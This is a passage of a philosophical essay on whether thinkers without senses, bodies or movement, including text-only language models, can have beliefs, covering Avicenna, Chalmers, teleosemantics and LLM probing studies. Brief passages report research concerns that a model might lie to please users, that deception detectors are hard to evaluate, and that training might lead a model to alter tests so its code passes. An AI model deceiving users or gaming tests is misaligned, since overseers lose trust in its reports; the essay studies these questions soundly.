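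Ruth Millikan gave ancestors a much larger role in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart is *for* pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. Even if a baby is born with a heart too malformed to pump, that heart is still for pumping. This is why doctors call it defective but would not call a kidney defective for failing to pump.

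The same reasoning applies to a person who has been completely paralysed from birth. Her ancestors formed beliefs about the weather and ran for shelter, and she inherited the mechanisms that made this possible. When she sees rain, her brain enters a state whose function is to help her deal with rain. No command reaches her muscles, so the state cannot perform this function, but it still has it. On Millikan's view, the state can therefore be a belief that it is raining, even if she never moves.

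Natural selection cannot have favoured each belief separately. No ancestor of the man with the brain implant had heard of Disney's *Robin Hood*, for example. Millikan addressed this problem by comparing beliefs to a chameleon's colouring. If a chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has sat on before, its skin is still supposed to match that pattern, because the mechanism that changes its colour has the general function of matching whatever is underneath. Similarly, people inherit mechanisms with the general function of producing beliefs that fit their surroundings.

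The comparison with the heart has a limit. A heart may be unable to pump even though pumping is its function, and a brain may likewise be too damaged to form beliefs. A paralysed woman's ancestors can explain why her state counts as a belief only if her brain still does its part in producing such states. If her brain is normal and only her nerves have failed, it presumably does, although she cannot act on the beliefs she forms.

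On Dretske's view, the girl with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy easily qualifies as having beliefs, because she has learned which glances bring her a cup. A person who had never controlled any muscle would be in a much worse position, because she would have had no movements for learning to strengthen. Her states might indicate rain, but they would never have come to produce an action because of what they indicated. Dretske's view could count her as having beliefs only if it counted mental actions. She might have learned, for example, that turning her attention to the window helps her find out about the weather. That would be learning from results, although the results would all be in her own mind.

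Papineau accepts both ancestry and learning as relevant history, since he counts learning as a form of selection. Learning requires neither muscles nor ancestors, so it also matters for language models and gives Swampman a way to acquire beliefs. If he burns his mouth on hot coffee and waits the next time, the result of his earlier action has begun to shape what he does. By Dretske's standard, he will soon believe that fresh coffee is hot, whereas on a theory that counted only ancestors, he could never have any beliefs. A lifelong vat brain that arose by chance is in the same position as Swampman, because it can learn from what happens to its simulated hands.

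Lightning might also strike the laboratory where the woman with the umbrella has volunteered to be paralysed, and produce an exact copy of her. The copy cannot move and has no past, but she sees the rain on the window, thinks "it's raining" and worries about washing she never hung out. According to Horgan and Tienson, she already believes that it is raining. A dispositionalist can agree, since the drug merely masks her readiness to take an umbrella. According to teleosemantics, she believes nothing, and will still believe nothing when the drug wears off and she picks up the umbrella. On all three views, her paralysis makes no difference to whether she believes that it is raining.

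## Thinkers with neither senses nor bodies

Philosophers have also imagined thinkers that sense nothing. Weather watchers cannot move, but they can see the sky, and a brain that has always been in a vat at least seems to itself to see one. A thinker with neither senses nor a body cannot notice rain or reach for an umbrella, so any beliefs it has must be very different from those of the woman who does both.

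### The floating man

Avicenna (Ibn Sina), a philosopher and physician of the Islamic world who died in 1037, described an early example. He asks readers to imagine themselves coming into existence all at once, as fully formed adults floating in air or in a void. They cannot see anything outside themselves or feel air against their skin, and their limbs are spread so that none touches another. Avicenna has no doubt that people in this state would affirm their own existence, but not that they had a hand, a heart or a brain, or that anything else existed.

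Scholars disagree about what this was meant to prove. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, read it as a response to Aristotle, who had defined the soul by its relation to a living body. Avicenna thought this definition explained what the soul does for a body but not what the soul is. He wanted to know whether a connection to a body is part of the soul's essence, and Adamson and Benevich find the test he needed in his logic:

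> Y is essential to X if and only if nobody can grasp X without grasping Y.

Someone can understand what a triangle is without thinking that its sides are equal, so equal sides are not essential to triangles. Likewise, the floating man grasps his soul without grasping any body, so a connection to a body is not essential to souls.

Kaukua (2020), in *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, objects that a person can be aware that he exists without knowing what he is. On Kaukua's reading, Avicenna was drawing attention to a self-awareness that people always have but rarely notice, and that does not depend on awareness of their bodies. Some theologians of Avicenna's day held instead that people are always aware of their bodies when they are aware of themselves.

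Critics usually accuse Avicenna of the "masked man" fallacy. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, illustrates it with someone who concludes that Peter Parker is not Spiderman because one can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spiderman. In the same way, the floating man's soul might be his brain, even if he doesn't know he has one. The objection is serious for anyone trying to prove that the soul is not physical. It matters much less here, because even a wholly physical floating man would believe that he existed, despite never having sensed or done anything.

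The man is still an imperfect case. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that his eyes work and his limbs could feel each other if they touched. He might also feel the position of his arms or picture things in his mind. His muscles are idle, but nothing in the story paralyses him, so a dispositionalist can say he is ready to act on whatever he believes. Chalmers suggests that one might strengthen the case by arguing that thinking cannot depend on capacities the thinker isn't using. A dispositionalist would reject this, because she thinks belief consists largely in readiness that people seldom use.

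### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers gave "Can a Large Language Model Think?" as his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He was responding to researchers who argue that language models do not think because genuine thought requires senses and language models have none. His main target is the premise that genuine thought requires senses, which he calls the sense-thought thesis and states as "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." More exactly, the thesis is that if someone thinks at a certain time, then necessarily she could sense at that time or earlier.

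This past-directed version requires only that a thinker once had senses, so a person who loses all of hers can go on thinking. Chalmers finds it in Aquinas and Hume. He also describes a present-directed version, which requires a thinker to have senses now, or something like them, such as the visual imagery that can survive blindness. That version is closer to Aristotle, who wrote that the soul never thinks without an image.

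The two versions have different implications for a case from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a woman has lost her senses but can still picture things, and an exact copy of her has just come into existence. On the past-directed version, the copy cannot think because it has never been able to sense, but on the present-directed version it can, because it has the same imagery as the woman. Philosophers who link belief to action face a similar choice about Swampman.

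Chalmers uses "thinking" and "sensing" broadly. Thinking includes believing, desiring, judging and wondering. Sensing includes anything that involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation. He also counts the senses by which people feel their own bodies, so that the thesis covers theories that ground thought in the body or in movement. He says one could replace "sensory" with "sensorimotor" to include the theories about movement, and that his arguments "will still go through just as well."

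Chalmers is arguing about all possible thinkers, not just humans. Aristotle and Aquinas believed that humans need senses to think but that God and angels do not. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never become able to think. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention in this context, could touch, taste and smell.

### Conceiving of a pure thinker

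Chalmers calls a being that can think, but has never been able to sense and has no imagery, a *pure thinker*. It has no inputs or outputs. His argument that such a being is possible has four steps:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to think that it isn't really conceivable or that it is impossible anyway.
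3. There is no convincing defeater.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

To make the case easier to imagine, he starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In an earlier talk, *Consciousness and Thought*, he had used a similar being, called Thinko, to argue that people's experience of thinking is not just sensory experience. He noted there that an opponent could accept that Thinko was possible and limit her own claim to human beings. A philosopher whose account of belief is meant to cover every creature cannot limit it in this way.

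It is unclear what someone conceives of when she imagines a pure thinker, one with neither senses nor a body. In Euclid's proof that no finite list contains every prime, for example, one multiplies the primes on a list together and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so there must be a prime that is not on it. Most people follow this by saying words to themselves or picturing symbols, and a pure thinker can do neither. *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based* argues that conscious thinking always has a sensory basis, although some of its components do not come from the senses. If so, a person who seems to conceive of a conscious pure thinker may only have left the imagery out of her description.

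Chalmers points out that pure thinkers might be possible even then, if a being without conscious experience can think. Ruling them out this way would require showing both that thought requires experience and that all experience is sensory. Many philosophers deny the second claim. For example, an English speaker and someone who knows no English can hear the same sentence and have different experiences. But Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, agrees with Joseph Levine that most such examples show only that understanding adds something to sensory experience, not that it could occur alone. Turner suggests that people meditating or floating in a sensory deprivation tank might be aware only of their thoughts. Like the floating man, however, they still have working senses.

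Uriah Kriegel's Zoe is closer to a pure thinker. She is a mathematical genius who has no sensory experience and feels no pleasure, pain or emotion, but she had sensory experiences in the past and still processes sensory information. Sacchi and Voltolini (2016), in *Another Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology*, agree with Kriegel's conclusion but think that describing Zoe is not enough to show that she is genuinely possible, so they offer a further argument.

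### Could thought have a hidden essence?

The defeater that Chalmers considers most important would be a discovery about what thinking is. Suppose that all human thinking turned out to involve a certain underlying state, and that only creatures with senses could be in that state. One might then say that a pure thinker was not thinking but "schminking", doing something that only resembled thinking. Chalmers doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and he says that schminking would be in many ways as good as thinking. He also considers five theories that might supply a hidden essence. In each case he thinks the theory is plausible for some thoughts but not for all:

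- *Concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation.* This is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the theory for human beings, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.
- *Thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings.* Putnam made a good case for this about water, but it is hard to make the same case about addition.
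- *Thinking extends into tools that the thinker uses.* Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed that it sometimes does, but their argument assumed that some thinking does not.
- *Thinking consists partly of bodily processes.*
- *Thinking consists partly of processes involving motor action.*

The theory about motor action matters most for inert thinkers, and Chalmers discusses it briefly. He cites reviews that favour the weaker claim that *some* thinking involves action, and says it is not very plausible that arithmetic requires a capacity to move. Locked-in patients who can do mental arithmetic partly support his view, but they had all acted before their injuries, so their abilities don't show that a creature that had never acted could do arithmetic.

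*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) reports George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that all knowledge is embodied or originates in embodied knowledge. Even quantum mechanics uses ideas that extend bodily experience, such as waves and particles. But its hardest ideas, such as superposition, have no bodily counterpart. Physicists still reason about superposition with the help of mathematics, which suggests that people can think about something without a bodily model of it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends only the moderate claim that a body provides some cognitive structures that training on language cannot. A pure thinker could lack those structures and still think.

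*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against the idea that giving a machine sensors and a body would let it understand things. It argues that machines lack a stake in their own existence, which living things have because of their metabolism. If thought requires a stake of this kind, a pure thinker without a metabolism is impossible. But a completely paralysed woman has a metabolism, so this view does not support the claim that belief requires a readiness to move.

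Some philosophers hold that the link with action is part of the *concept* of belief, so their objection doesn't depend on finding a hidden essence. If they are right, nobody can really conceive of a pure thinker with beliefs, and Chalmers's argument fails at its first step. His reply about schminking doesn't answer them, because it concerns beings that already meet every requirement in the concept of thinking. Against these philosophers, his argument relies on much the same intuition as Strawson's.

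But arithmetic makes the intuition stronger. A belief that it is raining is obviously useful to someone who wants to stay dry. It is much harder to say what a person who believes there are infinitely many primes is ready to do, apart from saying so or using the fact in another proof.

### What a pure thinker could believe

Chalmers argues that a pure thinker could think about more than numbers. It could think "I think, therefore I am", because the concepts of oneself, thinking and existence do not seem to depend on the senses. It could also have concepts such as object, part, cause, law and truth, and use them to form hypotheses about the outside world, such as that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that certain laws relate certain quantities.

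The thinker could have good reasons for such hypotheses if it can observe its own thoughts, because it might notice patterns in them and develop a small science to explain them. Otherwise, it can still do mathematics, but it will find it much harder to support any claim about what the world happens to be like.

A pure thinker would have an incomplete grasp of many everyday concepts. Chalmers compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never left a black-and-white room. A pure thinker might describe the structure of the colours without fully understanding what red is. It could understand some facts about walking theoretically, but it would not fully have the concept or know how to walk. It could describe space mathematically, and it might get an idea of time from the way one thought follows another. But it could not think "this cup is empty",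 because it perceives no cup for "this" to refer to. It also could not think about Barack Obama or water in the ordinary way, though a description it understood might happen to fit one of them.

The historian of philosophy Catherine Wilson thinks that a soul without a body would be "almost nothing", capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he thinks Wilson underestimates how much such a thinker could think about.

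A thinker with neither senses nor a body could hardly believe that it is raining. It might believe that some substance obeys certain laws, but not that the substance is wet or that people shelter from it. Its beliefs would therefore be weak evidence against the claim that a creature must act to acquire beliefs about ordinary things.

### Adding language

Chalmers then imagines a *thinker/talker*, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. It receives words in some digital form, or perhaps by telepathy, without hearing or seeing them. If it receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" and "Obama was US president from January 2009 through 2017", it can begin to think about Obama himself, because Obama helped cause people to use his name, and their use of it helped cause those sentences. It can acquire the concept of water in the same way.

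The thinker/talker can also learn from what people tell it, including historical facts and scientific laws. If someone says that a person across the room is hungry, it can reply that *that person* should eat. It cannot perceive the person, so it relies on the speaker's connection to them to refer to them. It still would not fully grasp red or walking, and perhaps not space.

A thinker/talker has no muscles, but it can ask questions, make requests and say what it believes, like a patient who spells with her eyes. A dispositionalist can easily accept that it has beliefs. A thinker that received language but could never reply would be a better test. Chalmers compares how a thinker/talker learns about Obama to how people learn names from conversations or newspapers, and reading a newspaper does not require a reply. If a thinker that could not reply learned from a weather report that it was raining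 in Bergen, it might have a belief about rain without ever having seen rain or done anything about it. However, Chalmers stipulates that the thinker/talker understands language, and does not explain how a being that had never spoken could come to understand it.

### Judging without wanting or deciding

Chalmers treats judging as the main example of thinking, but a judgement is an event, while a belief usually lasts. If a being judged that two and two are four but kept no trace of the judgement, it would not go on believing it. A pure thinker with beliefs therefore needs some kind of memory, though memory does not seem to require senses.

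A pure thinker must also be able to distinguish believing something from merely supposing it. When the woman with the umbrella supposes, while planning a picnic, that it will rain next Saturday, she does not reach for her umbrella. A pure thinker cannot show the difference through its behaviour, but it could do so in its reasoning, as in Euclid's proof. The thinker supposes that a finite list contains every prime, finds a contradiction and drops the supposition. It keeps the conclusion and can rely on it in later proofs. A sceptic could reply that a simple proof-checking program also keeps assumptions separate from theorems, and few people would say that it believes the theorems, so belief may require more than this separation.

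A thinker with neither senses nor a body might also lack desires, which Stalnaker's account would require a believer to have. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count motivation as one of four properties that make up intelligence, along with the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that an agent without a body could have all four, though they are defining intelligence, not belief.

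Chalmers's pure thinker seems to have at least one desire. It would be strange to set out to prove that there are infinitely many primes without wanting to find out whether there are. The thinker wants to know, believes that multiplying the primes and adding one will help, and therefore tries it. Its belief and desire together lead to an action, as the woman's do when she takes her umbrella, but its action takes place entirely in thought. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may have to involve mental action. So his pure thinker, like the patients who answered through brain scans, is no counterexample to the liberal view that a readiness to act in thought is enough.

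Testing the liberal view requires a being that wants nothing and decides nothing. Theorems occur to it, as an answer sometimes occurs to a person in the bath. It remembers them, and further theorems occur to it as a result. This being seems about as conceivable as Chalmers's, but it less obviously has beliefs. Weather watchers hope for rain and worry about seeds, whereas nothing matters to this being. A functionalist who asks only for a good enough fit with what people say about beliefs could either accept or deny that this being has them, because the being's states have the right effects on one another but never combine with a desire.

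A thinker with neither senses nor a body might not be able to think "I exist". In *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, Almotahari tentatively raises this problem for the floating man, drawing on Gareth Evans. To think "I", a thinker must understand the difference between "I think" and "it thinks". Perhaps this requires the ability to represent a space in which one could move and act, which may in turn depend on the faculties that the floating man cannot use. Chalmers's pure thinker might understand the difference in another way, because it can direct its own thoughts, but the being to which theorems simply occur cannot direct its thoughts.

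Almotahari compares the floating man to a case from Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined lying numb in a tank of tepid water, unable to see, speak or touch any part of herself. In the tank, she thinks, "I won't let this happen again!" This is a decision about what to do after she gets out, so even there she is planning to act.

### What Chalmers claims about language models

Chalmers claims to have rebutted one argument that language models cannot think, the argument from their lack of senses. He does not argue that they can think, and he sets aside several other arguments that they cannot, including the arguments that thought requires biology or consciousness and that language models do not intend to communicate. If language models can think, he expects a text-only model to have some of the same limitations as a thinker/talker, such as an incomplete grasp of red.

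He was equally cautious in his slides for a March 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He answered that they need such grounding for some kinds of understanding but not for understanding in general. He answered "mu", a word from Zen Buddhism for declining to say yes or no, to the question of whether the models of that time understood anything. He thought they might behave as if they understood without experiencing understanding, and that beyond this the question at some point becomes a dispute about words.

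## What a text-only language model does and how it was trained

A text-only language model has no muscles, senses or ancestors, but unlike a weather watcher, it produces text that people can read. Its inputs and outputs are much like those of Chalmers's thinker/talker. Chalmers stipulated that the thinker/talker understands language, but stipulating that a real machine does would not make it true.

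A text-only language model is now a limiting case. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked how the internal states of a system that has only dealt with text could be about the world. In a later blog post on the paper, they note that language models have since come to handle images more often and to work inside larger systems that use tools. The leading systems of 2026 do both. The text-only model still matters to this debate because people are seriously tempted to credit it with beliefs even though it has so little contact with the world.

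### One token at a time

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Suppose the text so far is "It was raining, so she took her". The vectors pass through many layers, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "took" may come to reflect the rain. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, which might be 60% for "umbrella", 20% for "coat" and 1% for "temperature". A simple program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

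The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it transforms the vectors. They stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the patterns that a particular text produces inside the network, and they last only while the model processes that text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights would hold a model's standing representations and the activations would hold its current ones. This resembles the difference between having believed for years that Rome was founded in 753 BC and thinking it now.

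Fixed weights make it harder to say that a language model has beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can adapt to what is in the conversation. For example, it may stop recommending an umbrella if the user writes that the rain has stopped. They accept that this might give the model current beliefs without lasting ones, because the change disappears when the conversation ends.

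### Other people's words and its own

In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text that people have already written. At each point it assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is:

loss = −ln P(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If the next word is "umbrella" and the model gave it a probability of 60%, the loss is about 0.5; at 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. GPT-3, an early large model, had more than a hundred billion weights and learned from hundreds of billions of words. Pretraining does not directly reward truth, so training on thousands of horoscopes makes a model better at continuing them.

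A pretrained model is not very good at conversation, so developers train it further. They may train it to imitate answers that people wrote, which again means predicting people's words. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and developers adjust its weights according to how well those answers score. When the scores come from human feedback, people rate some of the answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Developers also use AI systems to rate answers.

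### Is producing text a way of acting?

The network by itself only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls it a "completely passive entity" and thinks it misleading to speak of its beliefs. A chatbot combines the network with one program that repeatedly picks tokens and another that alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Shanahan accepts that a chatbot behaves. A dispositionalist could add that the network was already disposed to produce those replies if somebody ran the other two programs, since those programs contain no information about rain or anything else the replies mention.

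Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text can be acting in the full sense, because people now do so much in writing. They imagine a person who can act only through text, and write that "we see no barrier to such a being possessing beliefs and desires". The example is persuasive about action but less so about everything else that belief might need, because a person confined to text might still have seen rain and held an umbrella.

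Some text does more than describe. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which an early version of ChatGPT that had played the responder tended to make higher offers when it later became the proposer. An offer is a move in the game, so it has results that a remark about the game would not.

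Shanahan hesitates to use the word "belief" for a different reason, which is that a text-only chatbot cannot go and look at things. He imagines asking one whether a pot across the room is full of water. A person would walk over, look in and report back. He thinks the word originally belongs to scenes like this, in which someone finds something out and then changes what she says and does. In his view, it needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, then tools, then a robot body or a simulated one. He is discussing when it is appropriate to use the word, and says he is not making a metaphysical claim about what beliefs are.

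A text-only chatbot can find things out in something like Shanahan's sense, but only by relying on what people tell it. For example, it can ask the user to look in the pot and change its advice when the user replies that the pot is empty. The toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy also relied on adults to fetch things for them. But they could see whether the adult had brought the right toy, while the chatbot can check text only against other text.

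Relying on text also makes it hard to tell what a chatbot believes. If a woman says that it is dry outside but takes her umbrella, her neighbour will infer that she expects rain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that observers cannot compare words with actions in this way for a purely conversational model, because it has no strong distinction between acting and communicating. If it produces "it's raining in Bergen" in one conversation and "it's dry in Bergen" in another, nothing it does shows which it believes, if either.

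Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer from its movements what it believes. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to ascribe to a language model, which makes its beliefs harder to infer.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's interpretationism. On that view, if two ascriptions predict all of the model's behavior equally well, there may be no fact about which is right, so the problem may not be only a lack of evidence.

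Some distinction between acting and asserting remains even in text. If a user asked for a packing list for a walk in Bergen that afternoon, the chatbot might include an umbrella without asserting anything about the weather. If its packing lists, travel advice and answers to direct questions were all consistent with rain, that would be better evidence of a belief than any number of assertions alone.

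Language models often lack such consistency, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs, some of which would then be lies. The second reply makes the problem Smith and colleagues describe worse, because the model's beliefs could then differ from what it asserts.

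Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that use tools, because their actions can contradict their assertions. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence from these systems striking but inconclusive. A coding agent can make a plan, write a program, test it and change the plan when a test fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires, but the agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, and the agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last one.

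### Is training a history of acting?

A language model has no ancestors that ran for shelter. It learned from the writing of people who did, but their actions are not part of its history. Its training can give it a history of acting only if the results of its own outputs shaped it.

Pretraining meets this condition in a weak sense. The model makes a prediction, and the error changes its weights. But the prediction never affects what comes next, so the model is rather like the kitten that rode in the basket while another kitten chose the route. If the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 1% and the writer wrote "umbrella", the model still receives "umbrella" next.

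In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs determine what follows. If its answer begins "Bergen is usually dry in October", it has to continue from those words, and the rating of the finished answer helps determine how its weights change. This is much closer to Dretske's account of how a child learns to run indoors when it rains. Unlike the child, the model never gets wet, and it doesn't need to be shown its rating, but Dretske's account depends on what learning strengthens, whether or not the learner notices.

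In reinforcement learning, the consequences of a model's answer often depend on a rater's opinion. A rater who thought Bergen was dry would reward the model for saying so. For some tasks, developers can use a more objective test, such as running a program the model has written. Even then, the model may learn something other than the intended skill. Smith and colleagues note that training might encourage a model to alter the tests so that its program passes.

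### Tracking the world or fitting the text

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role that teleosemantics usually gives to natural selection, since weights that reduce error tend to survive. They think it is irrelevant that adjustments to weights, unlike genetic mutations, are not random. A harder problem is whether training selects a model's states for tracking things like the weather or merely for predicting what people write about them.

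Coelho Mollo and Millière approach this problem through a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no other language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar words, and nothing connects any of them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five ways in which representations might be "grounded", including links to the senses and links to other words. They argue that only one of these, a connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, solves Harnad's problem. This connection requires a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection that gives the representation the function of carrying information about it.

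Text already links a model causally to the world, because rain causes people to write about rain and their writing affects the model's weights. It is harder to give the model's states functions that involve the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback in particular can do this. For example, raters who mark down an answer that puts Bergen in Sweden judge it by where Bergen is, not by which words usually follow which. The survey *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they also allow for grounding without human feedback in limited domains. They hold that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

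Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Even if they are right, they have not shown that a language model believes anything, and they say that grounded states are probably not enough for understanding, knowledge or other mental capacities.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Language Models Rational?* that pretrained models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Their argument is that beliefs have to meet a standard of truth. Someone who isn't a head chef can imagine being one without making a mistake, but she is mistaken if she believes she is one. For the states of a pretrained model, the standard is whether they help fit the training text. A simplified and partly false picture of the world meets that standard if using it is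 how the model fits the text best.

They think other models might have beliefs. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, a camera can make a model's states respond to what is in front of it, and developers can choose training text because it is true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

One weakness in this argument is that natural selection favoured human brains for helping our ancestors survive and reproduce, and true beliefs were usually just a means to those ends. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about pretraining, where representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why being a means to something else disqualifies the model's states but not ours. They could reply that people have mechanisms whose specific function is to form true beliefs, but training might produce such mechanisms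 in a model too.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strong each belief is:

credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Hofweber and colleagues' method derives a model's credence in p from the probabilities the model assigns to replies such as "yes" and "no" after the question "Is it the case that p?" If it assigns 60% to assent, 20% to dissent and 20% to changing the subject, its credence is 0.75, because assent makes up 60 of the 80 percentage points that go to assent or dissent. This credence is a readiness to act only in the very narrow sense of a readiness to say yes. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail for a model that could lie, which is one reason to look at what happens inside the network.

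### Looking inside the network

In an early and influential experiment from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that reads information from a network's activations. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Later researchers suggested that the model chose its moves using thousands of narrow rules, so it may have represented the board without having a simple understanding of the game.

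Goldstein and Levinstein also describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The hidden state is like the weather, and the symbols are like a record of whether a neighbour carried an umbrella. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state. A text-only model might similarly develop internal states that track the weather from what people write.

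Larger models provide more direct evidence about whether such states guide what a model does. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.3, which takes only text, and Gemma 3, which can also take images but received only text in these experiments. They tested for a feature that some researchers treat as an indicator of consciousness, but said that finding it would not prove that a model was conscious. They defined a belief as a representation that arises inside the model in response to a question, and an action as the model's final answer.

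In one task, the researchers asked factual questions, often after giving the model a false answer. For example, they stated that George Auriol worked in London, when he actually worked in Paris, and then asked where he worked. While the model reasoned, they repeatedly copied its internal state into a second run of the same model, which had to complete a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the completion mentioned Paris, they counted that state as encoding Paris. They then subtracted the rate at which the states encoded the false answer from the rate for the true one. A positive result means that the states encoded the true answer more often.

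| What preceded the question | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| A neutral sentence that mentioned the false answer | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| The same, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| The same, attributed to an encyclopedia | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | 0.12 | −0.49 |

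These are medians over 300 questions. Stating a false answer as fact had a much larger effect than merely mentioning it, and an encyclopedia influenced both models more than an anonymous post did. Llama's internal states still favoured the true answer in every condition, while Gemma's came to favour the false one whenever the prompt asserted it.

To test whether the states caused the answers, the researchers took an internal state that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and repeatedly added it while the model reasoned. This shifted the odds between the answers in the expected direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These cases include shifts too small to change the answer.

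The models could also report on these states to a limited extent. After 30 labelled examples, they classified how strongly a possible answer registered inside them as low, medium or high, without being told what the labels meant. On the factual questions they were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a second task, about what a pronoun referred to, Llama did hardly better than chance.

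This is good evidence that internal states compete and help determine the model's answer, but weaker evidence that those states are beliefs. The measure detects only the concept of London, and someone can think about London a great deal without believing that Auriol worked there. The false answer was also most dominant when the model was instructed to defer to the user. A person given that instruction might answer "London" while still believing it was Paris. The measure may therefore track what the model is about to output rather than what it takes to be true. The experiment could not separate the two because the only "action" was an answer.

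### What models get wrong about movement

If some concepts depend partly on moving, a text-only model should have more trouble with those than with others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured things like how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of the feet, hands, mouth, head and torso.

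The researchers obtained ratings from four models on 18 scales and tested whether each model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings as well as people's ratings agreed with one another. The models reached this human level in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, produced all six of the successes on the senses and movement. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, reached the human level in 6 of 14 comparisons on the general scales and in none of the 22 on the senses and movement.

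GPT-4 sometimes did moderately well even where it fell short of the human level. Its average ratings for how much each word involves the hands and arms had a correlation of 0.66 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models' test also differed slightly from the one people took. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced something through the body, the models replied that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience it.

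Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about which muscles they use, so the text contains too little information, or concepts of movement may depend on having a body. They support the second explanation with evidence that damage to the motor cortex makes action words harder to process, although the neurosurgical lesion study mentioned earlier conflicts with this evidence.

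Other results make the first explanation more plausible. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training models on some of the human ratings, which gave them more information but no body, substantially improved their judgements about the senses and movement. The four models date from 2023. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not account for all of GPT-4's advantage. DeepSeek-V3 still had trouble with finer sensory and motor features.

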